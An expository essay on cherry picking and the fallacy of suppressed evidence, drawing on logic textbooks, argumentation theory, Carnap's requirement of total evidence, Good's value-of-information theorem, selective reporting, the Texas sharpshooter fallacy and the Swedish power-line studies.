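# Cherry picking as the fallacy of suppressed evidence, and how it differs from confirmation bias

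## What the fallacy of suppressed evidence is

Cherry picking is supporting a claim with evidence that favours it while leaving out available evidence against it. The name comes from picking only the ripest cherries, which gives a false idea of the tree's fruit as a whole. A cherry-picked case may contain no false statements. For example, a company that has tested a drug seven times can accurately describe its two successful trials and omit the other five.

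Logicians call the error that results from cherry picking the fallacy of suppressed evidence, or sometimes of incomplete evidence, and treat it as a defect of arguments. Statisticians encounter the same error when researchers choose which results to report. Psychologists study a related tendency, confirmation bias, which inclines people towards evidence for what they already believe. The logical question, which comes before the statistical and psychological ones, is what is wrong with an argument whose premises are all true and relevant to its conclusion.

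### Cogent arguments and the foaming dog

In logic, an argument is a conclusion together with the premises offered to support it. In a deductive argument, the premises, if true, should guarantee the conclusion. If every dog in a kennel has been vaccinated against rabies and Rex is one of those dogs, then Rex has been vaccinated, and nothing else we learn about him can undermine the inference while both premises remain true. An inductive argument aims only to make its conclusion probable, so a premise that supports the conclusion well on its own may no longer support it once another fact is added. This is why logicians look for suppressed evidence in inductive arguments.

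In the chapter *Informal Fallacies* of the textbook *A Concise Introduction to Logic*, Patrick Hurley calls an inductive argument cogent when its reasoning is good and its premises are true. The true-premise requirement includes the condition that the premises not ignore an important piece of evidence that "outweighs the presented evidence and entails a very different conclusion". An inductive argument that ignores such evidence commits the fallacy of suppressed evidence. In Hurley's example, a person reasons that most dogs are friendly and don't harm people who pet them, and concludes that the little dog coming closer is safe to pet. The argument ignores that this dog is excited and foaming at the mouth, which suggests rabies.

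The premise about most dogs is true, and someone who knew only that the animal was a dog could reasonably conclude that it was probably safe. But the person in the example can also see that this dog is excited and foaming, and few people would expect such dogs to be as safe as dogs in general. The error can't be found in the argument's form, because the same words would make a good argument about a calm dog. Detecting it requires knowing something about the dog, which is why logicians call this kind of fallacy informal.

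Hurley's wording has two small problems. "Entails" is too strong, because foam makes rabies likely but does not prove it. It is also odd to treat completeness as part of having true premises, since every premise in the example is true. Peter Suber separates truth from completeness in *The One-Sidedness Fallacy* (1998), a handout for a philosophy course at Earlham College. He writes that the premises of a one-sided argument may be both true and relevant, and that their only fault is being incomplete. The arguer persuades readers, and perhaps himself, that he has said enough to justify a judgment when he has not.

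Hurley classifies suppressed evidence as a fallacy of presumption, along with begging the question, false dichotomy and the complex question ("Have you stopped cheating on exams?"). In all of these, the arguer assumes something that needs support. With suppressed evidence, the arguer assumes that the premises leave out nothing important. This assumption is easier to see when it is written as a premise: most dogs are friendly; nothing sets this dog apart from most dogs; so this dog is safe to pet. The original argument persuades only while the second premise is unstated, because anyone who had looked at the dog would know it is false.

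Begging the question can also work by leaving a premise out, so the two fallacies are easy to confuse. One of Hurley's examples of begging the question is the argument that humans and apes obviously share ancestors because they look so alike. The argument needs the missing premise that looking alike is a sign of common ancestry. The missing fact about the dog, however, requires a different conclusion. A reader can tell the two fallacies apart by putting the missing statement back. This completes the argument about apes, though it is still open to dispute, but defeats the argument about the dog. Hurley concedes that the fallacies sometimes overlap. The argument about the dog begs the question if the gap is described as the missing premise "this dog is like most dogs," because the argument needs that premise to reach its conclusion.

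Hurley also applies the fallacy to arguments that ignore changes over time and to quotations taken out of context. An arguer who predicts fifty more years of low living standards in Poland, because the past fifty years were poor, ignores that Poland spent most of those years in the Soviet bloc and has since left it. An arguer who cites the Second Amendment to the US Constitution against a handgun law, and quotes only the words about the right to bear arms, omits the opening words about a well-regulated militia. Hurley infers from the full text that such a law would probably be constitutional. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), which held that the militia clause does not limit the right and struck down a ban on handguns. The truncated quotation was still a poor way to argue, since the dispute centred on the missing words. But logic alone cannot determine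 whether omitted evidence outweighs the rest, because that depends on the facts of the subject.

### Where other textbooks put it

Many lists of fallacies omit suppressed evidence. The list in Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, which is among the best-known logic textbooks, has changed since the first edition in 1953. That edition omitted even begging the question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fallacies*. A later version of the list has nineteen fallacies, but suppressed evidence is not among them.

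The entry closest to suppressed evidence is accent. Aristotle used the name for confusions between Greek words that differed only in pronunciation, and Copi extends it to cover misleading emphasis and quotation out of context. In one of Copi's illustrations, a ship's captain keeps noting in the log that the mate was drunk. The mate, left in charge of the log for a day, takes revenge by writing that the captain was sober. This is true but misleading, because the mate leaves out that the captain was sober on all the other days too. In a political case with the same structure, a Republican press aide in 1996 quoted Al Gore as saying that no proven link existed between smoking and lung cancer. Gore had spoken those words, but to describe what some tobacco-company scientists would claim, and had gone on to say that smoking does cause cancer.

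Copi classes accent as a fallacy of ambiguity, in which words shift their meaning between premise and conclusion. That fits the log entry and the clipped quotation, but not the foaming dog, where no word is ambiguous. The dog example would be closer to Copi's fallacy of accident, which is applying a rule that usually holds to a case whose special circumstances make it an exception. So Hurley's single fallacy covers examples that fall under at least two of Copi's. *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*, another textbook, has one entry for omitting key evidence and a separate one for ignoring counterevidence.

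These disagreements are partly about classification. Still, Hurley's category has the advantage of capturing what the log and dog examples have in common. In both, somebody draws a conclusion by wrongly assuming that nothing important is missing.

### One-sided arguments

Hurley examines a finished argument and asks what its premises omit. Other philosophers note that people argue with somebody, usually over several turns, and that what an arguer ought to include depends on the conversation. Douglas Walton developed this approach in *One-Sided Arguments* (1999). He defines a biased argument as one that lacks balance, in which the arguer keeps giving reasons for one position and rejecting whatever the other side brings. In a balanced argument, the arguer considers the arguments on both sides and judges which side has the stronger case.

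Bias in this sense is an ordinary feature of argument, and Walton does not condemn it wholesale. As van Laar (2005) summarises the position in *One-sided arguments*, whether one-sidedness is legitimate depends on the type of dialogue and the purpose of the argument. A seller who praises a car while haggling over its price breaks no rule, and the buyer knows what to expect. But an engineer who wrote an equally one-sided safety report on the car would do something wrong, because readers of a safety report rely on its author to weigh both sides. This view explains a good deal, but the hard part of applying it is deciding which type of dialogue is taking place, and people often disagree about that. For example, officials who brief the public on a threat may think of themselves as advocates for a policy, while their listeners think they are reporting facts.

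Jan Albert van Laar, a Dutch philosopher of argumentation, narrows the question to one type of dialogue, a critical discussion whose purpose is to settle a disagreement on its merits. A protagonist defends a standpoint *a* with a reason *b*, and an antagonist can ask why *b* should be believed and why it should be thought to support *a*. The protagonist answers with further reasons, and the antagonist can ask the same two questions about each. The questioning stops at statements the antagonist already accepts. Van Laar calls an argument one-sided, at a given turn, if the antagonist could still challenge some part of it, or has challenged some part and received no answer.

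By this definition, nearly every argument is one-sided when it begins, and van Laar sees no harm in that. An incomplete argument gives the other party something to respond to, and a protagonist who had to foresee every objection would be doing the antagonist's work as well. A one-sided argument becomes fallacious only when the protagonist declares, openly or by implication, that the discussion is over and won, a forbidden move that van Laar writes as "I win".

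His example is the American case for war with Iraq. In 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney presented the seizure of thousands of aluminium tubes, supposedly meant for centrifuges that enrich uranium, as irrefutable evidence that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear scientists disputed this because the tubes were too narrow, too thick, too shiny and too long compared with real centrifuge rotors, and seemed suitable for building rockets. The *New York Times* reported in 2004 that senior officials had repeatedly failed to fully disclose the scientists' contrary views.

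Van Laar reduces the official case to a single step: Iraq shipped tubes supposedly meant for centrifuges, so it is fully clear by now that Iraq is rebuilding its programme. A critic can still ask whether the tubes were for centrifuges, and whether such a shipment would show that a weapons programme existed. Both questions are open, but saying "fully clear by now" amounts to claiming that the dispute is already won. On van Laar's account, the officials could have offered the tubes as one piece of evidence, for others to question, without committing any fallacy. The inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no revived nuclear programme, but the argument would have been just as defective if they had found one.

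The definition improves on Hurley's by including overclaiming, which is a large part of the offence, but it has a weakness because it ties one-sidedness to what a particular antagonist accepts. An audience might already believe that the tubes were for centrifuges and that such tubes prove a weapons programme. That audience would have no challenge left to make, so under this definition the argument would not be one-sided towards them, and the official who declares victory would commit no fallacy, even while withholding the scientists' objections. Hurley's account handles this case better because it depends on the evidence rather than the listener's beliefs. An adequate account probably needs to require both that the arguer leaves out counterevidence and that they state the conclusion with more confidence than the full evidence would allow.

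### Intention, the buyer and the limits of disclosure

The word "suppressed" suggests a deliberate act, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* first describes an arguer who intentionally fails to use information that he suspects is significant. In its example, an employee defends buying a company computer because it runs the right programs and was under budget. He does not mention that he bought it from his brother-in-law at 30 per cent above the going price, or that a recent unbiased comparison of ten similar machines ranked it near the bottom. *Fallacies* also applies the name to cases where an arguer overlooks evidence by accident, but notes that the name is then misleading.

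The broader usage seems right. Someone who sees the foam and keeps quiet about it is dishonest, and someone who never looked at the dog is careless, but both arguments omit the same evidence, and a listener who trusts either one runs the same risk. Intention matters for judging the person, but a better test for judging the argument is a widely accepted definition of fallacious argument given elsewhere in the same Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. It covers the neglect of relevant evidence "that is available and that should be known by the arguer". By this test, someone who pets a rabid dog that shows no symptoms is unlucky but has not committed the fallacy, because they reasoned properly.

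Hurley gives an example in which the reader of an advertisement, rather than the advertiser, commits the fallacy. The advertisement offers sharp satellite television reception from an 18-inch dish for $199. It does not mention the substantial monthly fee, or that the system carries none of the local channels. A reader concludes that a small one-time payment will bring in every channel. The advertiser has stated some facts but drawn no conclusion, and so has made no argument that could be fallacious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a parallel case about threats. A young man reminds a newspaper editor that his father's store supplies 15 per cent of the paper's advertising revenue, and the editor decides that the young man's arrest is not newsworthy. The editor is the one who reasons badly, although the young man used a scare tactic.

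This is correct as logic but unsatisfying as a verdict on the advertiser. It is easier to accept if we separate presenting evidence from drawing a conclusion. Cherry picking happens in presenting evidence, and the advertiser has done it. The fallacy of suppressed evidence happens in drawing a conclusion, and the reader has committed it, at least if he could have found out about the fee by asking. If he couldn't have found out, then by the test of available evidence he reasoned as well as he could, and nobody committed a fallacy, although the advertiser misled him. An advertiser who states the conclusion himself, by telling the reader that $199 is all he will ever pay, also makes the faulty argument and is lying.

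Hurley suggests that the fallacy is perhaps most common in advertisements, and Suber ranks one-sidedness among the most common fallacies. Both may well be right, but neither supports the claim with counts. Textbook writers invent or select examples that show the error clearly. Readers can learn from these examples what the error is, but not how many advertisements or speeches contain it, or why people make it, whether from dishonesty, haste or confirmation bias. Answering those questions requires experiments and surveys of what people have published.

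Van Laar gives two apparent grounds for tolerating one-sidedness, one of which is that an arguer cannot deal with every part of an issue and every possible objection. Hurley's proviso is fairly lenient. The arguer must mention only evidence weighty enough to overturn the conclusion, not details such as the dog's collar or age. Rudolf Carnap's requirement of total evidence, that a probability should rest on all the relevant evidence one has, is stricter, but it governs what a person believes, not what they must say. Suber asks for much more than Hurley does, namely the best that can be said on each side. He wants students to write out the objections to their own thesis as carefully as the arguments for it, and then to answer them or else qualify the thesis, admit an exception or retract part of it. He also warns that the best objections tend to come from people whose circumstances the arguer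 cannot imagine, so no one can be sure of having considered them all.

On Van Laar's account, an arguer who cannot cover all the objections can weaken the claim instead of lengthening the argument, saying "this is some evidence" rather than "this settles it". That removes much of the difficulty, but somebody still has to decide which omitted facts are weighty enough to matter, and it is usually the arguer, who has a stake in the answer.

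The other ground van Laar mentions is advocacy, since people often expect an arguer to represent one side and make its case look as strong as possible. In court, the standard example, each lawyer may argue one-sidedly, but the judge and jury hear the evidence for both sides. Suber agrees that courts avoid one-sidedness this way, but denies that this gives the lawyer a reason to think one-sidedly. He replies that if the aim of winning excuses a one-sided argument, it also excuses every fallacy and deception that works. He adds that two-sided argument is usually the better way to win, since a lawyer who ignores the other side's strong points leaves the jury wondering whether she can answer them and risks being caught unprepared.

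The first of these replies is the better one, because an argument can persuade a jury without supporting its conclusion. That would be true even if two-sided arguments did not win more cases, and Suber gives no figures to show that they do. But the defence of advocacy depends on an arrangement in which someone else has the job, the skill and the information to supply what the advocate leaves out. Even then, the philosopher Trudy Govier, whom van Laar cites, denies that hearing both sides guarantees fairness, because many issues have more than two. Often there is also no effective second advocate. No one appears alongside the advertisement to state the monthly fee, and in 2002 the public heard far more from the officials than from the scientists who doubted them. American criminal courts do have a second advocate, but they still do not rely on the contest alone. The Supreme Court held in *Brady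 v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, since the defence cannot present evidence that only the prosecution has seen.

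## Why all the relevant evidence has to count

Another true premise can overturn the inductive argument that the little dog is safe to pet, but not the deductive argument that Rex has had his vaccine, because premises work by ruling out possibilities. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion holds in every situation that the premises leave open. An extra premise can only rule out more situations, so the conclusion still holds in any that remain. The conclusion of an inductive argument holds only in most of the open situations, or in the most likely ones, and an extra premise may rule those out.

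### Jones and the age brackets

Because inductive arguments are open to revision in this way, two of them can start from true premises and reach conflicting conclusions. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, gives the example of estimating the chance that a man named Jones will live at least fifteen more years. Jones is between 50 and 60, and people in that bracket have a probability *r* of living that long. He is also between 55 and 65, and people in that bracket have a lower probability, *s*. One argument therefore puts his chance at *r* and the other at *s*. Jones could quote *r* to help him get a fifteen-year loan, and a reluctant lender could quote *s*, without either of them saying anything false about the brackets.

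The conflict can be much sharper. Carl Hempel, in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), imagines a thousand urns of a hundred balls each. The first urn has 99 white balls and one black ball, and the rest have only black balls. Someone draws a numbered ticket to choose an urn, then draws a ball from that urn. The chance of a white ball is about one in a thousand, so the ball is practically certain not to be white. But if the ticket is number 1, the ball comes from the first urn and is practically certain to be white. Hempel points out that this can't happen with deductive arguments, because two valid arguments with contradictory conclusions cannot both have true premises.

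The obvious remedy is to combine the premises. Jones is between 55 and 60, so the relevant figure is the one for people of that age, which presumably lies between *r* and *s*. But *r* and *s* alone don't determine that figure, so it needs its own statistics. Hempel describes a case in which an outcome has a probability of 0.9999 given one fact and 0.0001 given another. Given both, it might be 0.9997, and a third fact might lower it to 0.00002. Someone who stops adding facts at a convenient point can therefore get almost any answer.

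### Carnap's requirement

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the general rule, called the requirement of total evidence, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950, p. 211). In a passage that Hempel quotes, Carnap wrote that in applying inductive logic, "the total evidence available must be taken as basis" for deciding how strongly a hypothesis is confirmed.

It allows for irrelevant facts. Write c(*h*, *e*) for the degree to which evidence *e* confirms hypothesis *h*. A person may use only part of the evidence, *e*₁, and leave out the remainder, *e*₂, if

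c(*h*, *e*₁ and *e*₂) = c(*h*, *e*₁).

The test applies to the omitted evidence as a whole. Someone can leave out two facts if one supports the conclusion as strongly as the other counts against it, but leaving out only the unwelcome one breaks the rule.

Carnap assigned the requirement to the methodology of induction, not to inductive logic itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, he held that when the rules of a language fix a statement such as "the probability of *h* given *e* is *r*", they alone make it true or false. Such a statement resembles one of arithmetic. On this view, the two probabilities for Jones don't contradict each other, because each is relative to its own evidence. Logic doesn't cover which facts a particular person knows, so the rule about using all of them falls outside it, just as a rule that surveyors must measure every side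 of a field belongs to surveying and not to geometry.

Hempel agrees, and calls the requirement a necessary condition of rationality in forming beliefs and making decisions. He adds that it would not be rational for an investigator to rely on evidence "he knew to be selectively biased". Carnap said that deductive logic had no counterpart to the requirement, but Hempel replies that valid deductive arguments satisfy it automatically, because their premises give the conclusion a probability of 1, and it stays at 1 whatever else we add.

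Carnap's division helps explain how the logic of a cherry-picked argument can be correct. The favourable evidence may support the conclusion exactly as strongly as the arguer claims. The mistake is to treat that degree of support as how strongly a person should believe the conclusion, when the person has more evidence or could easily find it.

### Why more evidence is better

In 1957, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a question that Carnap's view leaves open. Suppose we are thinking of betting on a horse, Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse will win is one number given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything we know about the race. If both numbers are correct relative to their evidence, why should we use the second when we bet? Nearly everyone would, but Ayer thought the logical view of probability could not explain why.

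The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had asked the same question in 1931, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. In her example, a card lies face down on a table. The chance that a card from a full pack is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But this card has a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both figures are correct, but the second seems better.

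Hosiasson answered by comparing two people who place a long series of bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates this with coins from a bag. Red coins land heads 80 per cent of the time and blue coins 30 per cent. Two in five coins are red, so the average across the bag is 50 per cent. At even odds, a bettor who can't see the colours expects to gain nothing. A bettor who can see them backs heads on red and tails on blue, and expects to gain 0.48 of the stake per toss. She could always ignore the colours and copy the other bettor, so she bets differently only when she expects to do better.

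The British statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result in a three-page note in 1967. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, reconstructs the proof using a walker who must decide today whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. Rain has a probability of 0.20. An umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and going without one is worth 0 either way. The expected utility of a choice is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. For taking the umbrella it is

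0.20 × 3 − 0.80 × 1 = −0.2,

so the walker should leave it at home and expect 0.

Now let the walker check a barometer first. If it has fallen, the probability of rain is 0.95, and if it hasn't, 0.15. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is then

- 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8 if the barometer has fallen
- 0.15 × 3 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.4 if it has not.

The best plan is to take the umbrella only if the barometer has fallen. Schurz's figures imply that this happens with probability 0.0625, the only value that makes the weighted average of 0.95 and 0.15 equal 0.20. The plan is therefore worth 0.0625 × 2.8 + 0.9375 × 0 = 0.175, compared with 0 for ignoring the barometer.

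Nothing in the argument depends on these particular numbers. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be what act *j* contributes to expected utility through the cases in which an observation has result *k*. Someone who observes first can choose the best act for each result, but someone who doesn't must choose one act for all of them. Good's theorem follows from the fact that

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

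In words, choosing the best act for each result has at least as much expected utility as choosing a single act for all the results. The two are equal only if one act is best whatever the observation shows. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note of the 1920s, and L. J. Savage had published a version in 1954.

Good argued that the theorem, which is about gathering new evidence, also applies to evidence we already have, which is what Ayer had asked about. Our existing evidence is a kind of record, he replied, and consulting a record is also an observation. The theorem therefore applies if consulting the record doesn't itself reduce utility. This also supports the textbooks' practice of counting readily available evidence as well as known evidence. In the umbrella case it gives a measure of "readily available", since checking the barometer is worthwhile as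 long as doing so reduces the walker's utility by less than 0.175.

### What the theorem assumes

In practice, the most important assumption is that the cost of getting the evidence is negligible. Skyrms describes several others in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the observation must not alter the thing observed. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. The person must also be certain that they will reason properly from the result and then choose the best act. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who expects to panic at a bad medical result and choose a worse treatment because of it.

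The theorem also assumes that a person's choice isn't evidence about circumstances it can't affect. For example, taking an umbrella doesn't make rain more likely, and the calculation assumes that it isn't a sign of rain either. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where an act's value depends partly on what choosing it would indicate about the world.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the gain under the theorem is only an average, calculated before the result is known. On one in twenty of the days when the barometer has fallen, the walker carries an umbrella through dry weather and would have done better not to look. Cherry pickers sometimes defend an omission by saying that the missing evidence was misleading. They may be right, but they need further evidence to show it, and they should include that evidence in the argument too.

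A more serious worry is that a proof about gains may have little to do with belief. Hosiasson conceded that her answer counted as a theory of knowledge only from a pragmatist's point of view. Paul Horwich later objected that Good's proof covers only practical actions. Schurz replies that a prediction can itself be the act, with its accuracy as the gain. A forecaster who ignores the barometer should always predict dry weather, and will be right 80 per cent of the time. One who predicts rain whenever the barometer has fallen will be right about 86 per cent of the time. This reply seems to work for anyone who wants true beliefs, but it won't persuade someone who would rather have pleasant ones.

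### Whether coherence is enough

Suppes thought that the requirement was unnecessary. He was a Bayesian, which means that he treated probabilities as a person's degrees of belief and held that rational degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability. Let *A* be the claim that Jones will live fifteen more years, and *B* the claim that he is between fifty and sixty. The axioms give

P(*A*) = P(*A* | *B*) P(*B*) + P(*A* | not-*B*) P(not-*B*).

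Anyone who knows Jones's age gives *B* a probability of 1. The second term is then zero, and P(*A*) equals P(*A* | *B*). The same reasoning applies to the bracket from 55 to 65. So for a coherent person who knows both facts, *r* and *s* must be the same number. According to Suppes, they seemed to differ because the argument combined probabilities from before the person learned Jones's age with a conclusion from afterwards. Coherent beliefs already reflect everything the person considers relevant, so no extra rule is needed.

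Suppes also doubted that anyone follows the rule as Carnap stated it. People forecast the weather, climb stairs and catch balls without listing their evidence.

Schurz answers that real people are far from coherent in this sense. They estimate the chance of rain from a few facts they recall that seem relevant. Someone who has seen two conflicting forecasts may think of only one, but must consider both to meet the requirement. Schurz adds that a person can suppress a fact and still be coherent. A walker who hopes for sun could become less sure that the barometer has fallen and adjust every other belief to match, but the resulting beliefs would lead to worse decisions on average.

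Suppes is right that the requirement adds nothing for a perfectly coherent reasoner who retains everything it has learned. But the fallacy of suppressed evidence is a mistake that people make, and for them Schurz's reply is convincing. It doesn't explain how to decide which of the countless things going on around us deserve attention, a problem Suppes considered more important. Suppes knew of no general principle for this, and neither Good's theorem nor Schurz's version of it provides one.

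### Six successes and a listener

Unlike someone reasoning from their own evidence, a listener has only what the arguer chooses to report. Suppose each trial of a treatment succeeds with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.5 if it does not. An arguer runs ten trials, with six successes and four failures, and mentions only the successes.

The likelihood ratio measures how much the evidence should change the listener's odds on the claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The listener multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio to get her new odds. Each success has a ratio of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, so six successes alone give 1.4⁶, or about 7.5. A listener who started at even odds would then think the claim about 88 per cent likely. But each failure has a ratio of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so including the four failures multiplies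 the result by about 0.13. The full record has a ratio of about 0.98, which makes it very slight evidence against the claim.

The arguer, who knows the full record, can satisfy Carnap's requirement in private by believing what all ten trials support. The listener's position is harder. Her evidence includes both the six successes and the fact that someone chose to tell her about them. How strong the report is as evidence depends on the selection rule, the procedure the arguer used to choose which results to report.

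| How the report of six successes came about | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| The arguer planned six trials and would have reported every result | 7.5 | 88% |
| The arguer planned ten trials and would have reported six successes if there were at least six, and otherwise nothing | 2.3 | 69% |
| The arguer would have kept running trials until there were six successes to show | 1 | 50% |
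| The arguer planned ten trials and reports every success, and the listener knows this | 0.98 | 49% |

In the third case, the listener learns nothing, because the arguer would eventually have had six successes to report whether or not the claim was true. In the fourth, she can work out the failures herself. The second case supports the point in LessWrong's entry *Filtered Evidence* that evidence someone has selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis can be very misleading, but can still be useful to a person who treats it with care.

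The same words can even support opposite conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), in the online collection Read the Sequences, describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker's rule was to mention every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) discusses the same coin, and the speaker in it never says anything literally false.

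The selection rule matters here because the arguer withholds evidence. A Bayesian listener who could see all ten trials of the treatment would calculate the ratio as 0.98 whether the arguer had planned ten trials or had planned to stop at the sixth success. Statisticians who use significance tests, however, usually take the stopping plan into account, just as they worry about hypotheses that researchers choose after seeing the data.

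Listeners seldom know the rule, but even a little doubt about it has a large effect. Suppose a listener is 90 per cent sure that the arguer planned six trials and would have reported them all, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he would have kept going until he had six successes. The ratio then falls from 7.5 to about 1.8. Even if the claim is true, six planned trials have only about a 12 per cent chance of all succeeding, while an arguer who keeps going always gets six successes. A perfect record should therefore make the listener more suspicious of how he obtained it.

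This gives honest arguers, but not dishonest ones, a practical reason to reveal how they chose their evidence, since listeners can then give it full weight. Good's theorem shows what an ideal reasoner would do with free evidence to pursue its own aims, but a speaker and a listener may have different aims. Suppose an umbrella seller has seen that the barometer is steady, and a customer would buy at a 20 per cent chance of rain but not at 15 per cent. The theorem implies that the customer is better off knowing the reading, but not that the seller has to mention it, and the same mathematics shows that the seller does better by keeping quiet. A duty to disclose needs some other basis, such as the trust that readers place in a safety report or the law that binds a prosecutor.

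## Choosing the claim after seeing the data

An arguer who reports every observation can still mislead by choosing a claim to fit them. The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is named after a story in which a Texan fires at a barn, paints a target around each bullet hole and invites the neighbours to admire his aim. Someone commits the fallacy by finding a pattern in data and then treating the same data as a successful test of that pattern.

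In Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers traces the Texas sharpshooter story to *The Logic of Chance* (1866) by the English logician John Venn. Venn describes a man who pointed to a bullet hole in the centre of a small chalk target on a door and said he had fired the shot from a hundred yards away. He had, but he "suppressed a rather important fact": he had aimed at the barn door in general and chalked the target around the hole afterwards. Jewish tradition attributes a version with arrows to the Maggid of Dubno, a preacher who died in 1804. The marksman had become a Texan by 1977, when the epidemiologist Seymour Grufferman used the story in a paper on Hodgkin's disease.

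Venn's phrase shows why the trick belongs with suppressed evidence. The man described the hole, the gun and the distance accurately, but hid how he had chosen the target. Unlike a cherry picker, who selects data to support a claim already chosen, the sharpshooter chooses the claim after seeing the data. Wagenmakers draws a similar contrast with a passage in Cicero about a man who shoots at a mark all day and is bound to hit it sometimes. If that man shows people only his hits, he is cherry picking, which takes many shots, whereas the sharpshooter needs only one.

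Venn thought that people often practise this deception without knowing it, which is easy to do with maps of disease. *Currents of Fear* (1995), a documentary in the American television series Frontline, followed parents in Omaha, Nebraska, who had listed eleven children with cancer living within a mile of an electrical substation. On their map, four postal districts crossed by power lines seemed to have two to three times the average amount of cancer. But the parents had drawn their boundary around cases they already knew about, and cases are never spread evenly, even when only chance is at work. A densely populated district a few miles away, also crossed by power lines, had five cases, less than half the expected number.

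### The arithmetic of many tests

Statisticians can calculate how often a search through pure noise will turn something up. They call a result significant at the 5 per cent level if, with no real effect, a result at least that extreme would occur no more than 5 per cent of the time. A single test of a non-existent effect therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing. For twenty independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one "significant" result is

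1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A researcher who runs all twenty tests and reports only the successful one, as though it had been the only test, presents an event with a 64 per cent probability as one with a 5 per cent probability.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, the threshold for each is 0.25 per cent, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5 per cent. The correction also works when the tests overlap, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is 5 per cent. The 64 per cent figure, however, assumes that the tests are independent. Tests that share data tend to produce false alarms together. In the extreme case, repeating one test twenty times on the same data leaves the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, even without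 the correction.

The stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss. A study large enough to detect a given effect 80 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level would detect it only about 41 per cent of the time at the 0.25 per cent level.

### The Swedish power lines

A favourite illustration of the fallacy is a Swedish study of power lines, but the popular retelling gets the study and most of what followed it wrong. In that retelling, researchers surveyed people living near high-voltage lines for some 800 ailments and found childhood leukaemia four times as common among them as among people further away. Later studies then failed to find any link. The story seems a clear example of the fallacy because, with 800 ailments, a few alarming results would be almost certain by chance.

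Feychting and Ahlbom (1993), in *Magnetic fields and cancer in children residing near Swedish high-voltage power lines*, tested whether magnetic fields from power lines increase cancer in children. The study population was 127,383 children who had lived within 300 metres of a major line between 1960 and 1985. Sweden's cancer registry listed 142 cases among them, including 39 of leukaemia, and the researchers randomly chose 558 children from the same population for comparison. Because everyone in the study had lived near a power line, the comparison was between stronger and weaker magnetic fields, which the researchers calculated partly from records of how much current the lines had carried.

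Children exposed to at least 0.2 microtesla had 2.7 times the leukaemia risk of the least exposed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.0 to 6.3. When the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.3 microtesla, the relative risk rose to 3.8, with an interval from 1.4 to 9.3. They found no support for a link between exposure and brain and nervous-system tumours, lymphoma or all childhood cancers combined.

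The number 800 probably comes from Frontline, which reported nearly 800 risk ratios in the researchers' full report. Feychting and Ahlbom's *Magnetic fields and cancer in people residing near Swedish high voltage power lines* (1992) covers childhood cancers and, in adults, only leukaemia and brain tumours. It has so many ratios because the researchers measured exposure in several ways. They calculated the fields at diagnosis and also one, five and ten years earlier, according to *The Science and Politics of the EMF Puzzle*, an attack on the documentary by Microwave News, a newsletter that took the risk seriously. The 800 were therefore overlapping comparisons of a few diseases, many of them involving the same 39 children. On average, chance would make about 40 of 800 comparisons significant, but because these comparisons overlapped, false positives would come in clumps and the study had far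 fewer than 800 separate opportunities for error.

The critics in the documentary still had a point when they complained that the published article concentrated on the strongest results. One said he could pick ratios from the full report that would seem to prove that power lines protect children from leukaemia. The fourfold risk depends on the higher cut-off and on the historical calculations, since Microwave News concedes that present-day fields showed no association. Ahlbom replied in the newsletter that any epidemiological study needs many analyses, to see whether they agree. That justifies running many analyses, but not quoting only one of them. The article's abstract does give both cut-offs and the negative findings for other cancers, so the fault lies at least partly with those who repeated only the largest figure.

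The researchers also didn't invent the leukaemia claim after seeing their data. American studies had been linking power lines to childhood cancer since 1979. But leukaemia wasn't the only candidate. An earlier Swedish study, which Olsen (1992) describes, had found more brain tumours and somewhat less leukaemia near the lines.

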